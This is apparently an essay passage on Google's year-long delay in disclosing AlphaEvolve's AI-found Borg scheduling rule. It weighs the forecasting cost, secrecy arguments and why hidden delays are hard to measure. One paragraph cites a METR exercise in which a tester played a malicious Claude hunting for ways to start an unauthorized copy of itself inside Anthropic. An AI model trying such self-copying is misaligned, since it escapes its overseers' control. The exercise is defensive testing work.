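Outsiders can sometimes take measurements themselves. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page describes a July 2026 study of contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Over a year, the share of working days on which contributors completed a very large piece of work rose from about 2% to about 8%. Epoch AI treats this rise as a sign of help from AI. Such a study requires a public record of who changed what and when, and Google keeps Borg's code private.

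### Small gains and large ones

One could also argue that the delay didn't matter because the gains were so small. A few days of progress is well within the uncertainty of any forecast about AI, so even a perfectly informed outsider would have had no reason to change a plan or a policy. No published source seems to make this argument about the delay, so it too is the author's own, although Novikov and colleagues come close when they call the gains "moderate".

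*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports this argument. It retrained small models with and without various innovations of the past decade. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the efficiency gain at 2023 levels of computing came from switching from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The many smaller innovations together contributed little. If that is right, a slightly faster kernel would do little to advance the field.

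The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and Ho notes that the conclusions extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond that. He also thinks much of the recent progress came from better data, which the experiments didn't cover.

There are two good replies to the argument from size. One is that small gains add up. Suppose AlphaEvolve found another 1% saving in training time every month. After a year, the twelve savings would have cut training time by 11%. At *g* = 10 that is worth 19 days, so progress would be about 5% faster. At *g* = 3 it is worth 40 days, or 11%. This acceleration is noticeable but not dramatic, and it assumes that AlphaEvolve keeps finding 1% savings.

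How far such savings build on each other depends on the returns to software research, a number that measures how much more progress comes from more research effort. AI systems that do their own research would improve faster and faster if the number is above 1, while their improvement would gradually slow if it is below 1. According to Epoch AI, published estimates lie on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. A single kernel doesn't help show which side is correct, because people chose the problem, built the test and installed the result.

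The more troubling reply is that a company could hide a large gain in the same way as a small one, and would have a stronger motive to do so. A discovery that halved the cost of training would be worth 3.6 months of progress at *g* = 10 and 7.6 months at *g* = 3. Because progress is concentrated in a few big changes, a single secret could account for most of a company's lead. If Google had kept the transformer secret instead of publishing it in 2017, outsiders would have misjudged the state of AI by far more than a few days.

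The size of AlphaEvolve's gains is a good reason not to worry about this delay, but it is no reassurance about the next one. Ho's point about data is also relevant, since synthetic training data is one of the uses of AlphaEvolve for which Google gives no figures.

### Keeping details from rivals

Secrecy can also be justified. METR, which wants more openness overall, concedes that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection against theft. It compares AI disclosure to the disclosure of software flaws, which security researchers don't announce publicly as soon as they find them. Chan and colleagues accept that companies may need to restrict commercially sensitive figures to auditors or a few government officials. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies give critical information to selected employees and government agencies, and suggest that governments might offer better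 security or access to energy in return. None of them defends Google's silence about AlphaEvolve, but their concessions could support a defense of it.

Someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast might be glad that Google waited. Competitors can learn from a description of AlphaEvolve that the method works and roughly how to build it, as the quick release of OpenEvolve showed. If Google had published in spring 2024, its rivals could have been speeding up their own training a year earlier. Stix and colleagues mention a similar idea, that companies might withhold information to make the race between them less intense, though they see this as a likely development and don't recommend it.

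This defense works better for the agent than for the scheduling rule. Google had tailored the rule to its own mix of jobs, so a competitor with different jobs and machines would have gained little from copying it. Google could also have reported, without describing the rule or the agent, that a language model had helped save 0.7% of its computing. That would have given rivals less of a hint than the FunSearch paper already had.

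Google's conduct doesn't suggest that it took the danger very seriously either. It described ECO in detail while AlphaEvolve was still unannounced, and later published enough about AlphaEvolve for others to copy it. Google may have had a commercial motive for waiting, but the public got nothing from the delay. The arguments for secrecy based on theft and racing apply to a powerful model or a major new training method, but not to a formula that balances processors against memory.

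### What exactly went unreported

Google could have reported the scheduling rule, the agent that found it, or any assessment of the agent's risks without reporting the other two. Part of the disagreement comes from treating all three as a single secret.

Forecasters need results, such as the Borg rule and its 0.7% gain, because they want to know how much AI is speeding up its own development. It also helps them to know that a tool like the agent exists, since a tool that has produced one small gain might soon produce a large one. Google has sometimes reported a tool without any internal result, as with FunSearch in 2023. For at least a year, it reported neither the Borg rule nor the agent that produced it.

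A separate question is whether anyone checked that the agent itself was safe to use. The white paper describes tests of the code that AlphaEvolve wrote, such as the verification of the chip circuit, but no tests of the agent. Google may have judged that an agent confined to a few marked blocks of code needed no safety assessment, which would have been a defensible decision in 2024. Outsiders can't tell whether Google made an assessment and kept it private or never made one.

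METR's argument is mostly about this last item. METR wants companies to publish how they decide whether a model is safe to develop and use, and to let independent experts examine those decisions, but it doesn't ask them to share everything about their models. A company can do that and still keep its efficiency gains confidential. Wiblin, in *Landmark new METR report*, describes an assessment of roughly this kind, in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be a malicious version of its model Claude and looking for ways to start an unauthorized copy of it within the company. A reader can learn about the company's defenses from this exercise without knowing how much time Claude saves its engineers.

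Commercial sensitivity is a fair reason to withhold the details of a tool, a weaker reason to withhold the size of a result, and hardly ever a reason to withhold the fact that a safety assessment took place. The paper *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, which had appeared by April 2026, cites both METR's essay and the proposals by Chan and colleagues.

### The delays that nobody can see

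Outsiders learn about a delay only when it ends, so the AlphaEvolve case can't show that AI companies typically wait about a year before reporting such gains.

Suppose a company starts using ten AI-made improvements on the same day. It announces one after six months, one after a year and two after three years, and never announces the other six. After eighteen months, outsiders know of two improvements, with an average delay of nine months. After three years they know of four, and the average has risen to almost two years. Throughout, they can't tell that most of the improvements are still secret.

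Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends before every patient has recovered. They can correct for these cases, which statisticians call censored, because they know how many patients are still ill and how long each has been in the trial. An outsider studying AI companies has no list of the unannounced improvements. Statisticians call such data truncated, and they are much harder to correct because estimating the number of missing cases from the announced ones requires an assumption about how companies decide what to announce.

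It is also unclear which way the missing cases would change the picture. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong benchmark results for marketing and leave out weak ones. If internal gains follow the same pattern, the hidden ones are mostly small. But if companies behave as Stix and colleagues fear, they will hide their biggest advantages and publish the rest. Both could happen at once if companies don't bother to report dull results and someone objects to publishing important ones.

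Even a full list wouldn't give a rate without a decision about what to count. ECO made about 6,400 changes to Google's code in a year, and Google reported them all in one paper. Counted separately, these changes would outnumber everything else and make Google look very open, but counted as one improvement, they would carry the same weight as seven lines in Borg. AlphaEvolve is also an unrepresentative choice, because it attracts attention for the phrase "over a year", and nobody would have studied the disclosure lag of a system that Google announced after two weeks.

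A single case can show that something is possible. The white paper's acknowledgments list 18 people who led, assisted, advised on or reviewed the scheduling work, in addition to AlphaEvolve's own developers. Many of them must have known about the rule in 2024. If any of them mentioned it in public, hardly anyone noticed. So a large company can use a rule produced by an AI system to change how it runs its entire fleet, and dozens of people can know about the change for a year before the outside world does.

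Measuring how often this happens would require a dated list of the AI-made improvements a company uses, including the unannounced ones, and currently only the company could compile it. The closest thing Google has released is an incomplete list of chips with AlphaChip layouts.
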